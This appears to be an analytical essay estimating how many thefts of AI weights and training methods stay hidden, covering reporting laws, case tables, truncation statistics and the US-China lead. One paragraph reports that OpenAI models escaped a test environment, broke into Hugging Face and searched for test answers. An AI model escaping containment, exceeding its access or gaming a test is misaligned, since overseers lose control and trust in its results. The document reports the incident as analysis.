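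The wording causes more trouble. Aschenbrenner did not define a "key" breakthrough, so two people who knew about the same leak could disagree about whether it counted. Elsewhere in the essay he made the prediction conditional, writing that China might well obtain the breakthroughs if security did not improve. Security probably did improve. In 2024 he wrote that laboratories could barely defend against amateurs, which would put them around SL1, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly close to SL3. He probably exaggerated how weak their security was, but a defender of the forecast could still say its condition no longer held.

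The size of the American lead over China is weak, indirect evidence that secrets have leaked. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they protected their secrets, but the lead is about seven months. It could also be that short because Chinese researchers are better than he thought, or because distillation and published research accounted for much of their progress.

Aschenbrenner also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that "all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Andreessen gave no evidence in the passage. If his claim were literally true, Chinese companies would have less reason to put effort into distillation, unless the state withheld the downloads from them. The weaker claim that China has some sources in some laboratories is quite plausible.

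To be scorable, a forecast has to cover the disclosure as well as the theft. For example, "By the end of 2030, an American court or government agency will have publicly found that a Chinese developer obtained a secret training method in 2025 or 2026" can be settled on a known date. Its probability should be lower than the probability of a leak, as with the Manifold question about stolen weights.

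### Which laws require a report

New AI laws may do little to shorten the disclosure lag for stolen weights, because most of them cover such a theft only if somebody gets hurt. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, including the theft of weights, which counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth concerns models that deceive their developer.

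The European Union goes further in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act. The code lists copying weights out of a company's systems as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach that signatories should report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. The Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

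| Law or code | Does it cover stolen weights? | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the theft results in death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only if the theft results in death or injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual report |
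| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office | 5 days for a first report | Nothing automatically |

If a Chinese company stole an American model and quietly used it to improve its own, the theft would injure nobody, and the three state laws would not require the victim to report it to any of these offices. Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws should cover model theft even when it causes no harm.

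None of the definitions mentions stolen training methods. A hack that exposed a company's training code might count as a serious breach under the European code, but a leak by word of mouth would not, and it also falls outside the SEC's rule.

Even if a company filed a report, outsiders might learn almost nothing from it. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and a forecaster could not tell from an anonymous annual summary which company had lost what. The European authorities have to keep business secrets confidential, but the AI Act lets them share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so an American agency could in principle learn from them about a theft in the United States.

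Voluntary disclosure fills some of the gap. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena think that OpenAI may not have been legally required to report this. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and others were trying to trace the attack. A company that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would usually be the only victim, and nobody else would be pressing it for an explanation.

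## What the cases share, and how many thefts remain hidden

Half of the modern thefts described so far became public within about two years. That figure understates the typical delay because the recent thefts that will take longest to surface are not yet known, a bias called right truncation. If half of all thefts never surface and the rest take two to five years on average, each publicly known theft from the past four years represents 3.5 to 6.4 thefts in total. The assumption that half never surface is the weaker of the two and affects the result more.

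### The dated cases side by side

The table lists the cases in the order the thefts began, except for distillation, which comes last because much of what it collects isn't confidential. The public date is the date of the jury verdict for ASML and of the first official accusation for distillation.

| Case | Thief | Theft began | Noticed | Public learned | Dwell time | Disclosure lag | Concealment time |
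|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, atomic bomb | Insider | August 1941 | 1949 | early 1950 | about 8 years | months | about 8½ years |
| Koval, atomic bomb | Insider | about 1944 | by the mid-1950s | November 2007 | about 10 years | over 50 years | about 63 years |
| Hall, atomic bomb | Insider | late 1944 | by April 1950 | 1995 | about 5 years | about 45 years | about 51 years |
| Nortel | Hackers | 2000 | 2004 | February 2012 | at least 4 years | about 8 years | about 12 years |
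| ASML | Insiders | 2015 | by 2016 | November 2018 | about 1 year | about 2 years | about 3 years |
| Samsung | Insiders | 2016 | by January 2024 | January 2024 | unknown | unknown | about 8 years |
| NXP | Hackers | late 2017 | early 2020 | November 2023 | just over 2 years | nearly 4 years | about 6 years |
| Google | Insider | 21 May 2022 | about 29 December 2023 | 6 March 2024 | 19 months | 68 days | 21½ months |
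| OpenAI | Hacker | early 2023 | by April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | at most about 4 months | at least 14 months | 15 to 18 months |
| TSMC, deputy manager | Insider | 2023 or 2024 | unknown | July 2026 | unknown | unknown | about 2 to 3 years |
| TSMC, Chen Li-ming | Insiders | August 2023 | summer 2025 | 5 August 2025 | nearly 2 years | weeks | 2 years |
| F5 | Hackers | late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | about 20 months | 67 days | about 22 months |
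| Volexity's unnamed victim | Hackers | about March 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 | at least 18 months | about 9 months | at least 27 months |
| CISA's unnamed victim | Hackers | 11 April 2024 | not published | 4 December 2025 | probably about 17 months | unknown | nearly 20 months |
| TSMC, Chen Wei-chieh | Insider | May 2024 | by January 2026 | 5 January 2026 | up to 20 months | a few months at most | 20 months |
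| xAI (alleged) | Insider | 25 July 2025 | by 14 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | under 3 weeks | about 2 weeks | 34 days |
| Distillation linked to DeepSeek | Customers | by late 2024 | autumn 2024 | 28 January 2025 | unknown | about 1 to 4 months | at least 1 to 4 months |

The 13 thefts from Nortel to xAI stayed hidden for a median of two years and a mean of 3.4 years, using the midpoint where the dates give a range. Adding the three atomic spies raises the median to only 2.4 years but the mean to more than ten. Forecasters should leave such famous cases out of any average.

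The four thefts that began before 2018 took about seven years on average to become public, while the nine that began in 2022 or later took less than two. Truncation could explain much of the difference, since no theft from 2022 or later has had time to stay hidden for twelve years, as the Nortel theft did.

#### Before or after detection

Hackers and employees went unnoticed for similar lengths of time, most often between one and two years, but the hacks took longer to become public after discovery. The median disclosure lag was at least 14 months for the five hacks where it is known and about two months at most for the five insider thefts. The different incentives that TSMC and NXP faced probably explain most of the gap, since a court can reach an employee more easily than a foreign hacker.

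F5 is an exception among the hacks because it had to file a report. The American government kept quiet about Hall and Koval, which makes them exceptions among the insiders. The insider pattern therefore holds for ordinary companies that can go to court, but it might not hold for an AI laboratory whose government asked it to keep quiet.

#### What made the thefts public

Police or prosecutors revealed five of the 13 modern thefts: the Samsung case, the Google case and all three at TSMC. Civil suits revealed the thefts at ASML and xAI. F5 disclosed the theft it suffered in a report to its regulator. A security firm and a government agency described intrusions at victims they did not name.

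Newspapers exposed the remaining three hacks, at Nortel, NXP and OpenAI. Each victim had known for more than a year without telling the public what happened, and the story depended on a reporter finding someone who would talk or piecing it together another way. This suggests that there are other hacks for which no journalist found a source. These three cases are better evidence of how many thefts stay hidden than the criminal cases, which the authorities would have made public anyway.

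#### Who noticed

ASML discovered its theft itself, as did TSMC in its first case, and a Nortel employee spotted the intruders at Nortel. But NXP, Google and TSMC, in the Chen Wei-chieh case, needed a lead from outside. Their security teams had missed the thefts for between about 18 months and just over two years.

Government spy-catchers have a similar experience. *Be Aware*, a guide on Military.com, lists four main ways of detecting spies: reports from American sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from a friend or spouse, and the spy's own mistakes. A company fully controls only the monitoring, and the best source, an informer on the other side, is available only to governments. As an example of delay, the guide cites Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee arrested in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet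 intelligence.

### Correcting for thefts that are not yet public

Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty with AIDS in the 1980s. Many people with HIV learned they had it only when they developed AIDS years later, so a list of AIDS patients left out everyone who was infected but had not yet developed it. The list included people infected in the previous year only if they had fallen ill unusually fast. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews the methods that statisticians developed to deal with this problem. In espionage, the theft corresponds to the infection, and the news report or indictment corresponds to the diagnosis.

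The correction can be large even for short delays. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) estimated the time between catching COVID-19 and showing symptoms from 65 early cases. The correction raised the estimated mean from 3.49 days to 4.69, and it raised the estimated risk of symptoms taking longer than 14 days more than tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.75%. It therefore mattered most for the longest delays, which are also the ones a forecaster of hidden theft needs to know about.

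Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, adapted these methods for insurers, who need to know how often companies get hacked. They estimate F, the fraction of incidents that become public within a given time, and divide the number of known incidents from each month by the F for that month's age. If 40% of incidents surface within a year, ten known incidents from a year ago imply about 25 in total. In the most recent months of their data, the raw counts fell but the corrected counts rose. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that delays also differ between industries, so F may differ between an AI company and a hospital.

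The same illusion may affect official studies of spying. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. Among those who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more. The share fell to 26% for those who began in the 1980s and 18% for those who began between 1990 and 2015. Herbig calls this trend heartening for counterespionage.

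Some of the improvement may be real, because people who began in the early 1990s had more than twenty years to be caught. But the authorities have had decades to find the spies of the 1950s, while somebody who began in 2008 and was still spying in 2015 would not be in the data. Herbig also reports that some old spies came to light only after her previous study in 2008. The share of long careers in the latest group will probably rise as more of its members are found.

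#### The formula

Suppose that thefts happen at a steady rate of *r* a year over the past *T* years, and that *q* is the never-discovered share. The other thefts are discoverable, and F(*u*) is the chance that a discoverable theft is public by *u* years after it began. A theft that began *u* years ago is then public today with probability (1 − *q*) × F(*u*). Adding up these probabilities for every possible starting date gives the number of thefts that the public should expect to know about:

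expected public thefts = r × (1 − q) × ∫₀ᵀ F(u) du

The true number of thefts is *r* × *T*, so dividing it by the expected public count gives the number of thefts for each publicly known one.

A simple choice for F is the exponential distribution, in which a theft that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing each month. If the mean delay is *m* years, F(*u*) = 1 − e^(−u/m), and the integral is T − m(1 − e^(−T/m)).

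For the past four years, *T* = 4. With a mean delay of two years, the integral is 4 − 2(1 − e^(−2)), or 2.27. If half of all thefts never surface, this falls to 1.14. As many thefts therefore become public in those four years as are committed in 1.14 years, so there are 4/1.14, or 3.5, thefts for each public one.

If the mean delay is five years, the integral falls to 1.25 and the effective period of observation to 0.62 years, so there are 6.4 thefts for each public one. Under this assumption, most of the extra hidden thefts will surface eventually, but too late to help anyone estimate the American lead today.

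The two delays fall on either side of the 3.4-year mean of the modern cases. Truncation and the selection of famous cases both affect that mean, so it shows only that two and five years are reasonable values to try.

### What the formula implies for AI laboratories

Excluding mere allegations between American companies, the OpenAI breach is the only theft in the table that began within the past four years, became public, and took secrets from a leading AI laboratory. One public theft implies 3.5 thefts in total, 2.5 of them still hidden, if the mean delay is two years, and 6.4 in total, 5.4 of them still hidden, if it is five years.

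A single case is a very small sample, though. If there had been about 17 thefts and the mean delay were two years, there would still be a 5% chance that only one or none had become public. The estimate is also sensitive to the starting date. Ding began copying Google's files about half a year before the period starts, and extending the period to include him would nearly double the estimate, from 3.5 thefts to between six and seven. "Several hidden thefts" is a fair summary of this calculation, and any more exact number would be misleading.

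#### Zero known thefts of model weights

The public count of model weight thefts is zero, so dividing it by the fraction of thefts that become public gives zero, whatever that fraction is. This doesn't show that nobody has stolen any weights. It is more useful to ask how high the rate of theft could be before the lack of public cases became surprising.

If thefts happen independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−r × E), where *E* is the number of effective years of observation. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which happens when *r* × *E* is about 3. If every theft became public immediately, four years with no publicly known thefts would give a limit of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 thefts a year. If half of all thefts never surface and the rest take an average of two years to do so, *E* is 1.14 and the limit rises to 2.6 a year. If the average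 delay is five years and half still never surface, the limit is 4.8 a year.

The absence of news reports can exclude only rates above these limits, so the limits are not estimates of the true rate. A rate of 2.6 a year would mean more than ten thefts of weights in four years, which is hard to believe given how the Chinese companies behaved when they wanted Claude's hidden reasoning. But the evidence against such a rate has to come from facts like their behavior. The limits also cover all thefts of the relevant kind, so a forecaster who cares only about the best models at the top two companies has to decide how many of the thefts would be from those companies.

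#### What silence says about thefts that are still hidden

Suppose a forecaster already assumes a rate of, say, one theft of a leading model's weights every ten years, or 0.1 a year. That implies 0.4 expected thefts over four years. If the mean delay is two years and half of thefts never surface, the forecaster should expect 0.11 thefts to be public by now and 0.29 to still be hidden.

Before checking the news, the forecaster would put the chance of at least one theft at 33%. Finding no public cases eliminates the 0.11 expected public thefts but doesn't change the 0.29 expected hidden ones. The chance of at least one hidden theft is 1 − e^(−0.29), or about 25%, the same as before the forecaster checked. If the rate is known and thefts are independent, the absence of public cases gives no information about the number of hidden ones. With a five-year mean delay, the chance of at least one hidden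 theft is 29%.

Nobody knows the rate, however, and the absence of public thefts is some evidence about it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rates of 0.1 and one theft a year are equally likely. With the two-year delay, the chance of seeing no public thefts in four years is 89% at the lower rate and 32% at the higher one. Seeing none therefore shifts the odds to about 74% for the lower rate and 26% for the higher. The chance of at least one hidden theft falls from 60% to 43%. Four years without a public theft should reassure this forecaster somewhat, but much less than it might seem at first.

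The assumption that thefts are discovered independently is also doubtful, as the cluster of BRICKSTORM discoveries showed. Suppose ten thefts have occurred, each with a 50% chance of still being hidden. If their discoveries are independent, the chance that all ten are hidden is about 0.1%. If one group carried out all ten using a method that defenders may or may not have learned to recognise, the chance could be as high as 50%. In that case, having no reports of ten thefts is hardly more surprising than having no report of one, and the upper limits of 2.6 and 4.8 a year are too low.

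### How much the assumptions about delay matter

The table gives the total number of thefts for each public one over four years, for different delays and never-discovered shares.

| Mean delay | No thefts stay hidden for ever | Half stay hidden for ever | 80% stay hidden for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16 |

Famous cases probably overstate the delay before a theft becomes public. Ordinary breaches of personal data come out much faster. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, found an average of 102 days between breach and notification in 430 American notification letters from 2014. The breached organisations had a legal duty to send those letters, and stolen personal data are easier to recognise than stolen trade secrets, so 102 days is probably too short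 for the latter. But if half of all thefts never surface, there are more than two thefts in total for each public one, even with a mean delay of six months.

The exponential distribution has the opposite fault of predicting too many quick discoveries. With a two-year mean, 39% of discoverable thefts should become public within a year. Among the 13 modern cases, only the alleged theft from xAI did, even though truncation should make quick discoveries overrepresented. Sangari and Dallal's estimates for cyber incidents suggest a different distribution, in which organisations discover only 8% to 18% of incidents right away and the rest surface after longer delays that cluster around a typical value.

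The shape of the delay distribution makes little difference if the typical delay is short compared with the period observed. If every discoverable theft surfaced after exactly two years, there would be four thefts for each public one instead of 3.5. The shape matters much more when delays are long. If every discoverable theft took exactly five years to surface, no theft from the past four years would be public yet, and a count of zero would put no limit on the rate of theft.

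Delays also change over time. In Sangari and Dallal's data, the short delays averaged under 60 days until early 2016 and about 140 days by early 2018. They tested their correction by predicting how many recent incidents would surface in the following year. Using data up to the end of 2017, it predicted too few for 2018, and using data up to the end of 2018, it generally predicted too many for 2019. Their correction had these errors even though it was based on a large database of incidents, so one based on 13 hand-picked cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

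#### A rising rate of theft

When thefts become more frequent, a larger share of them are recent, and recent thefts are the most likely to still be hidden. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* makes the same point about epidemics, where truncation shortens the observed delays most while cases are increasing.

The formula above assumes a steady rate of theft, which is unlikely for AI, since the leading laboratories' secrets are worth far more than they were four years ago. At a Hoover Institution (2024) workshop, the economist Milan Quentel cited an FBI figure of a 1,300% increase in Chinese espionage cases over a decade, or about 30% a year. If thefts from AI companies grew at that pace and half never surfaced, there would be 4.0 thefts for each public one with a mean delay of two years, and 7.6 with a mean delay of five.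 If thefts doubled every year, the ratios would be 5.2 and about 10.

The FBI's figure counts cases that investigators opened, so it may partly reflect that they were looking harder. A doubling every year is only a guess at how fast thieves' interest in AI has grown. Still, any growth in the rate of theft raises the estimate above the steady-rate figure, and a fall in the rate over the same period seems very unlikely.

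#### How AI staff differ

AI researchers change employers often and discuss their work with people at other companies, perhaps more than engineers in most industries do. This affects the two parts of the calculation in opposite directions.

It probably shortens the time between a company noticing a theft and the public learning of it, which was about 14 months at OpenAI and eight years at Nortel.

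But the same habits also increase the number of leaks that nobody notices. Two researchers comparing training methods may not think of it as theft. For stolen methods, a mean delay of six months to two years with 80% of thefts never discovered might be a better guess than a two-year delay with 50% never discovered. The 80% estimate gives about six to nine thefts for each public one. The never-discovered share should be lower for model weights, because stealing them requires copying a large amount of data.

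### Estimating the share that never surfaces

Researchers cannot work out from public cases what share of thefts is never discovered, however many cases they collect. Suppose there is one theft a year and all of them eventually surface, or two a year and half never surface, or ten a year and 90% never surface. If the thefts that surface take two years on average to do so, each scenario produces an average of 2.27 public thefts over four years, with the same pattern of dates.

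Seaman and colleagues prove the statistical version of this. If some delays are longer than the period observed, the data determine only the pattern of delays among the cases that have surfaced. A curve that fits this pattern perfectly could describe all the cases or only a thousandth of them. Seaman and colleagues also warn that a small group with very long delays can go unnoticed even when all the known delays are short.

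An estimate of this share therefore has to come from outside the public cases. Researchers have tried several methods, mostly in other fields.

#### Comparing places with different laws

Data breach laws differ between American states. Some states publish the letters that companies send to the state attorney general, some require companies to inform credit agencies, and many let a company stay silent if it decides that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Bisogni and colleagues used these differences to estimate how each rule affected the number of breaches that became public, allowing for the number of firms in each industry and state.

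Publishing the letters was associated with 43% more known breaches, and the exemption for harmless breaches was associated with 21% fewer. Bisogni and colleagues calculated that if every state had adopted the strictest version of all three rules, the public would have known of 1,264 breaches in 2015 instead of 781. This means that at least 38% of breaches were not publicly known.

The 38% figure is a minimum, because companies don't send letters about breaches they haven't detected or have illegally decided to conceal. It also comes from a field in which companies must notify the people affected. No general law requires a private American AI company to report a stolen training method, so the missing share of such thefts is probably higher.

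#### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a later catch. If they mark 100 fish and ten of the next 100 they catch are marked, the lake probably holds about 1,000. Ormosi's *A tip of the iceberg?* applies this method to price-fixing cartels, which have the same reasons for secrecy as spies. Its results suggest that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms involved.

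In principle, someone could do the same for industrial espionage with two lists, such as thefts that companies detected themselves and thefts that an intelligence agency learned of from foreign sources. If each list contained ten thefts and two were on both, the estimated total would be about 50. The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a theft more likely to appear on the other. Careful thieves tend to stay off both lists, so the real total would be higher. Companies and agencies also tell each other about thefts, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

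No one seems to have published such a calculation for thefts from AI companies, and the agency's list would be secret anyway. But a government with both lists could work out in an afternoon a much better figure than any outsider could.

#### The East German files

The archives of East Germany's spy agency come closest to a complete count. Quentel and his co-authors have records of 365,000 items sent home by about 8,000 spies, of whom about 1,500 were still active in 1989. They searched more than 17,000 pages of historical research, along with newspapers and other sources, and could find real names for about 250 of the spies, or roughly 3%.

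The share that West Germany caught could be higher or lower than 3%. Police may have arrested people whom the researchers could not match to a code name, and some of the 250 became known only because East Germany had collapsed. But anyone among the other 97% who stole from a Western company is still anonymous more than thirty years later, so the company could not learn from the news that this person had worked there.

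Fischer (2002), in *West-Arbeit des MfS*, a review in the CIA's journal, writes that East Germany recruited 20,000 to 30,000 agents in West Germany over the whole Cold War, and that the West learned the extent of the operation only after the Berlin Wall fell. In early 1991, a member of the citizens' committee that had helped to disband the Stasi said that 2,000 Stasi agents were still living undetected in western Germany (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Stasi Agents in Western Germany, Official Says*). That is more than the 1,500 whom Quentel counts as active in 1989. If both numbers are roughly right, West German counterintelligence had identified very few of the agents in place when the Wall fell.

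East Germany is an extreme case, because its spies shared a language and often family ties with their targets, and its service was one of the best in the world. Many of its agents were also of little use. Quentel mentions a library secretary whose only job was to photocopy books any West German could borrow, and people who reported when planes flew over a military base. Counting them makes the hidden share of important thefts look larger than it was.

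#### Whether the hidden thefts are the important ones

An estimate of the American lead depends as much on how important the hidden thefts were as on how many there were, and the evidence on their importance conflicts. The 250 East German spies whom the researchers could name were more productive than the rest, and the top 5% of all the spies supplied 60% to 70% of the high-value information. If AI espionage worked the same way, the public thefts would include many of the biggest, and the six or nine hidden thefts for each public one would matter less than their number suggests.

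But historians identified many of those spies after the files had opened, and productive spies had left longer trails and attracted more interest. While a theft is still secret, the victim has more reason to hide it if it is serious. Amir and Levi, in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later exposed, and expected companies to have disclosed the mild ones and withheld the severe ones. Skilled thieves also pick valuable targets and avoid detection better than amateurs do. Everyone involved in thefts from AI laboratories in the past few years still has reasons for secrecy, so the hidden thefts are probably at least as serious on average as those the public knows about.

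## How much hidden theft changes estimates of the AI lead

Suppose the best American models are seven months ahead, and there is a 25% chance that a Chinese developer has gained four months from an undisclosed theft. The expected lead is then six months, because there is a 75% chance that it is seven months and a 25% chance that it is three. This adjustment applies only to thefts that have not yet affected a released model, because the seven-month figure already includes the effect of the others.

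### Current measures of the lead

Epoch AI's seven-month average covers models from 2023 to December 2025, when the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best private models by an average of four months. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so this gap is a reasonable guide to China's position, though a Chinese company may keep a better model private.

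The US government's testers report a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Z.ai model, released in June, was similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking tasks, matching an American model from February.

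DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90%, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or by accident, because the questions circulate online. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so six to eight months is probably the more reliable range for the first half of 2026.

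The estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, differ even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index. On Epoch's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different Artificial Analysis index, suited to comparisons over time, and put the gap at 95 days.

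Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in late October, adding more private tests and harder tasks. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version but fell sharply under the new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, now ranks twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | Date | Months behind |
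|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | April 2026 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own data | April 2026 | about 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | June 2026 | about 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka, Progress Index | July 2026 | about 3 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Intelligence Index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
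| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, Progress Index | November 2026 | about 2 |

The estimated lag also depends on the day of measurement. By Raschka's method, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the model had not changed. Moonshot's last two flagships came out roughly 100 days apart. If that continues, the average lag is about 50 days longer than the release-day lag that headlines report.

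Some widely quoted figures give the lead as a difference in scores rather than in months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). A forecaster needs to know how quickly the score rises to compare 2.7% with CAISI's eight months.

### How a score difference becomes months

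CAISI's method borrows from exam design. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, plots each model's ability against its release date, and reads the lag off the chart as the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines.

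Epoch's index works on a similar principle, and forecasters often convert a gap in points into months by dividing it by the rate at which the best score rises. According to Epoch AI, that score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap equals about six months.

This conversion is reliable only if the rise is steady. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a Washington think tank in October 2026, puts the gap on Epoch's chart at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. At 14 points a year, the November 2025 gap equals just under eight months, which fits Epoch's average. The September 2023 gap comes to 22 months, well above Epoch's maximum of 14 months, because the 14-point rate does not apply to 2023.

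Converting points to months at 14 points a year also gives a longer lag for open-weight models than Epoch AI does. Their average gap in 2026 was 8 points, which converts to nearly seven months, but Epoch reports four. An earlier Epoch estimate put the gap at about 7 points, or three months. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, so the best models may have improved faster in 2026 than the long-run trend. Where an older model with a similar score exists, counting the months since its release is safer than dividing the gap by an annual rate.

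The scores are uncertain too. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, the width of that interval equals almost four months of progress.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to match today's best American model. It projected that Moonshot would need 8.6 months and Z.ai 8.8 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched to a limited group on 7 April 2026. The backward-looking gap was about five months. About seven months after Mythos Preview launched, K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 considers Fable 5 nearly equal to Mythos Preview. The forward-looking gap is the one that a theft of weights would shorten, since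 a thief who has copied the best model doesn't need to develop its equal.

### Why past theft should not be subtracted again

If stolen methods have already cut China's lag from ten months to seven, a forecaster who learns of the theft and lowers the estimate to four months counts the theft twice. The theft helps explain why the lag is seven months, but learning of it doesn't change the lag.

The same goes for thefts that nobody has discovered, so most of the hidden thefts estimated earlier don't change the estimate of the current lead. Hidden thefts matter in three other situations, one of which is when the thief has not yet released a model that uses what was stolen.

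Another involves models that their owners have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, while the public got the comparable Fable 5 only in June, about three and a half months later. Chinese companies hold models back too, for periods that outsiders rarely know. The lead in private models is roughly

private lead = released lead + American holding time − Chinese holding time

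If the released lead is seven months, the American holding time is three and a half months and the Chinese holding time is one month, then the private lead is nine and a half months. A spy who copied Mythos Preview in February could have removed most of that lead, but a comparison of released models would not have shown the change. The thief might also never release the copy, for instance if an intelligence agency used it for hacking.

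The remaining situation is a forecast of what would happen if security improved. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and help from American models. Its concern is whether American companies could slow down for safety without China catching up.

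The more Chinese AI progress has depended on undiscovered theft, the less of their lead American companies would lose in a pause that cut off the theft. Suppose Chinese developers keep pace with American ones, and a quarter of their yearly progress comes from American sources. If the American companies paused for six months and cut off those sources completely, the Chinese developers would make four and a half months of progress, and a seven-month lead would fall to two and a half months. If undiscovered theft meant that the share was really half, they would make only three months of progress, and the lead would fall to four months. But more past theft would make an insecure pause more dangerous, because the thieves would be copying from companies that had stopped advancing.

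In practice, theft would not stop all at once, and a developer would keep the methods it had already stolen. Better security would therefore widen the lead gradually, as those methods went out of date.

### What weights and insights are worth

Stealing the best American model gives a company a large but temporary benefit. If the American lead is seven months and the company has the copy running one month after the owner finished training it, the company is six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Its own research continues as before, so the benefit shrinks by a month every month, and after six months its own models are as good as the stolen one. The benefit averages three months over that period.

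This calculation assumes that the thief learns nothing from the copy. Dave Banerjee has argued that a thief learns little about research from weights alone, which is mostly right. Weights are the product of a training run and don't contain the data, the code or the record of failed experiments. The owner will build its next model using that record, which the thief won't have.

A thief can still build on stolen weights in some ways. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation in the strict technical sense needs information that companies don't expose when they sell access to a model. Someone with the weights would have that information and could use it to train other models. A stolen model good enough to do AI research could also speed up the thief's own work, and the gain could then grow for a while instead of shrinking.

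A stolen insight gives a smaller gain at first but can carry over into later models. RAND's figures imply that a method that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about three months of the lead, so two such methods would be worth about six months if they work independently. A method that the thief had already found, or would have found within a month, is worth almost nothing.

| What the thief takes | Gain at first | Gain six months later | What the thief needs |
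|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model, running after one month | about 6 months | none, unless the thief can build on them | enough chips to run the model |
| One method that halves training computing power | about 3 months, once used | up to 3 months | chips, data and engineers to train a new model |

Knowing which methods fail may be as useful as knowing one that works. Epoch AI compared the research budgets of three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed theirs when they went public. At all three, final training runs used less than half of the computing power that went into research and development. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments, and a thief who had the leader's results could skip many of them.

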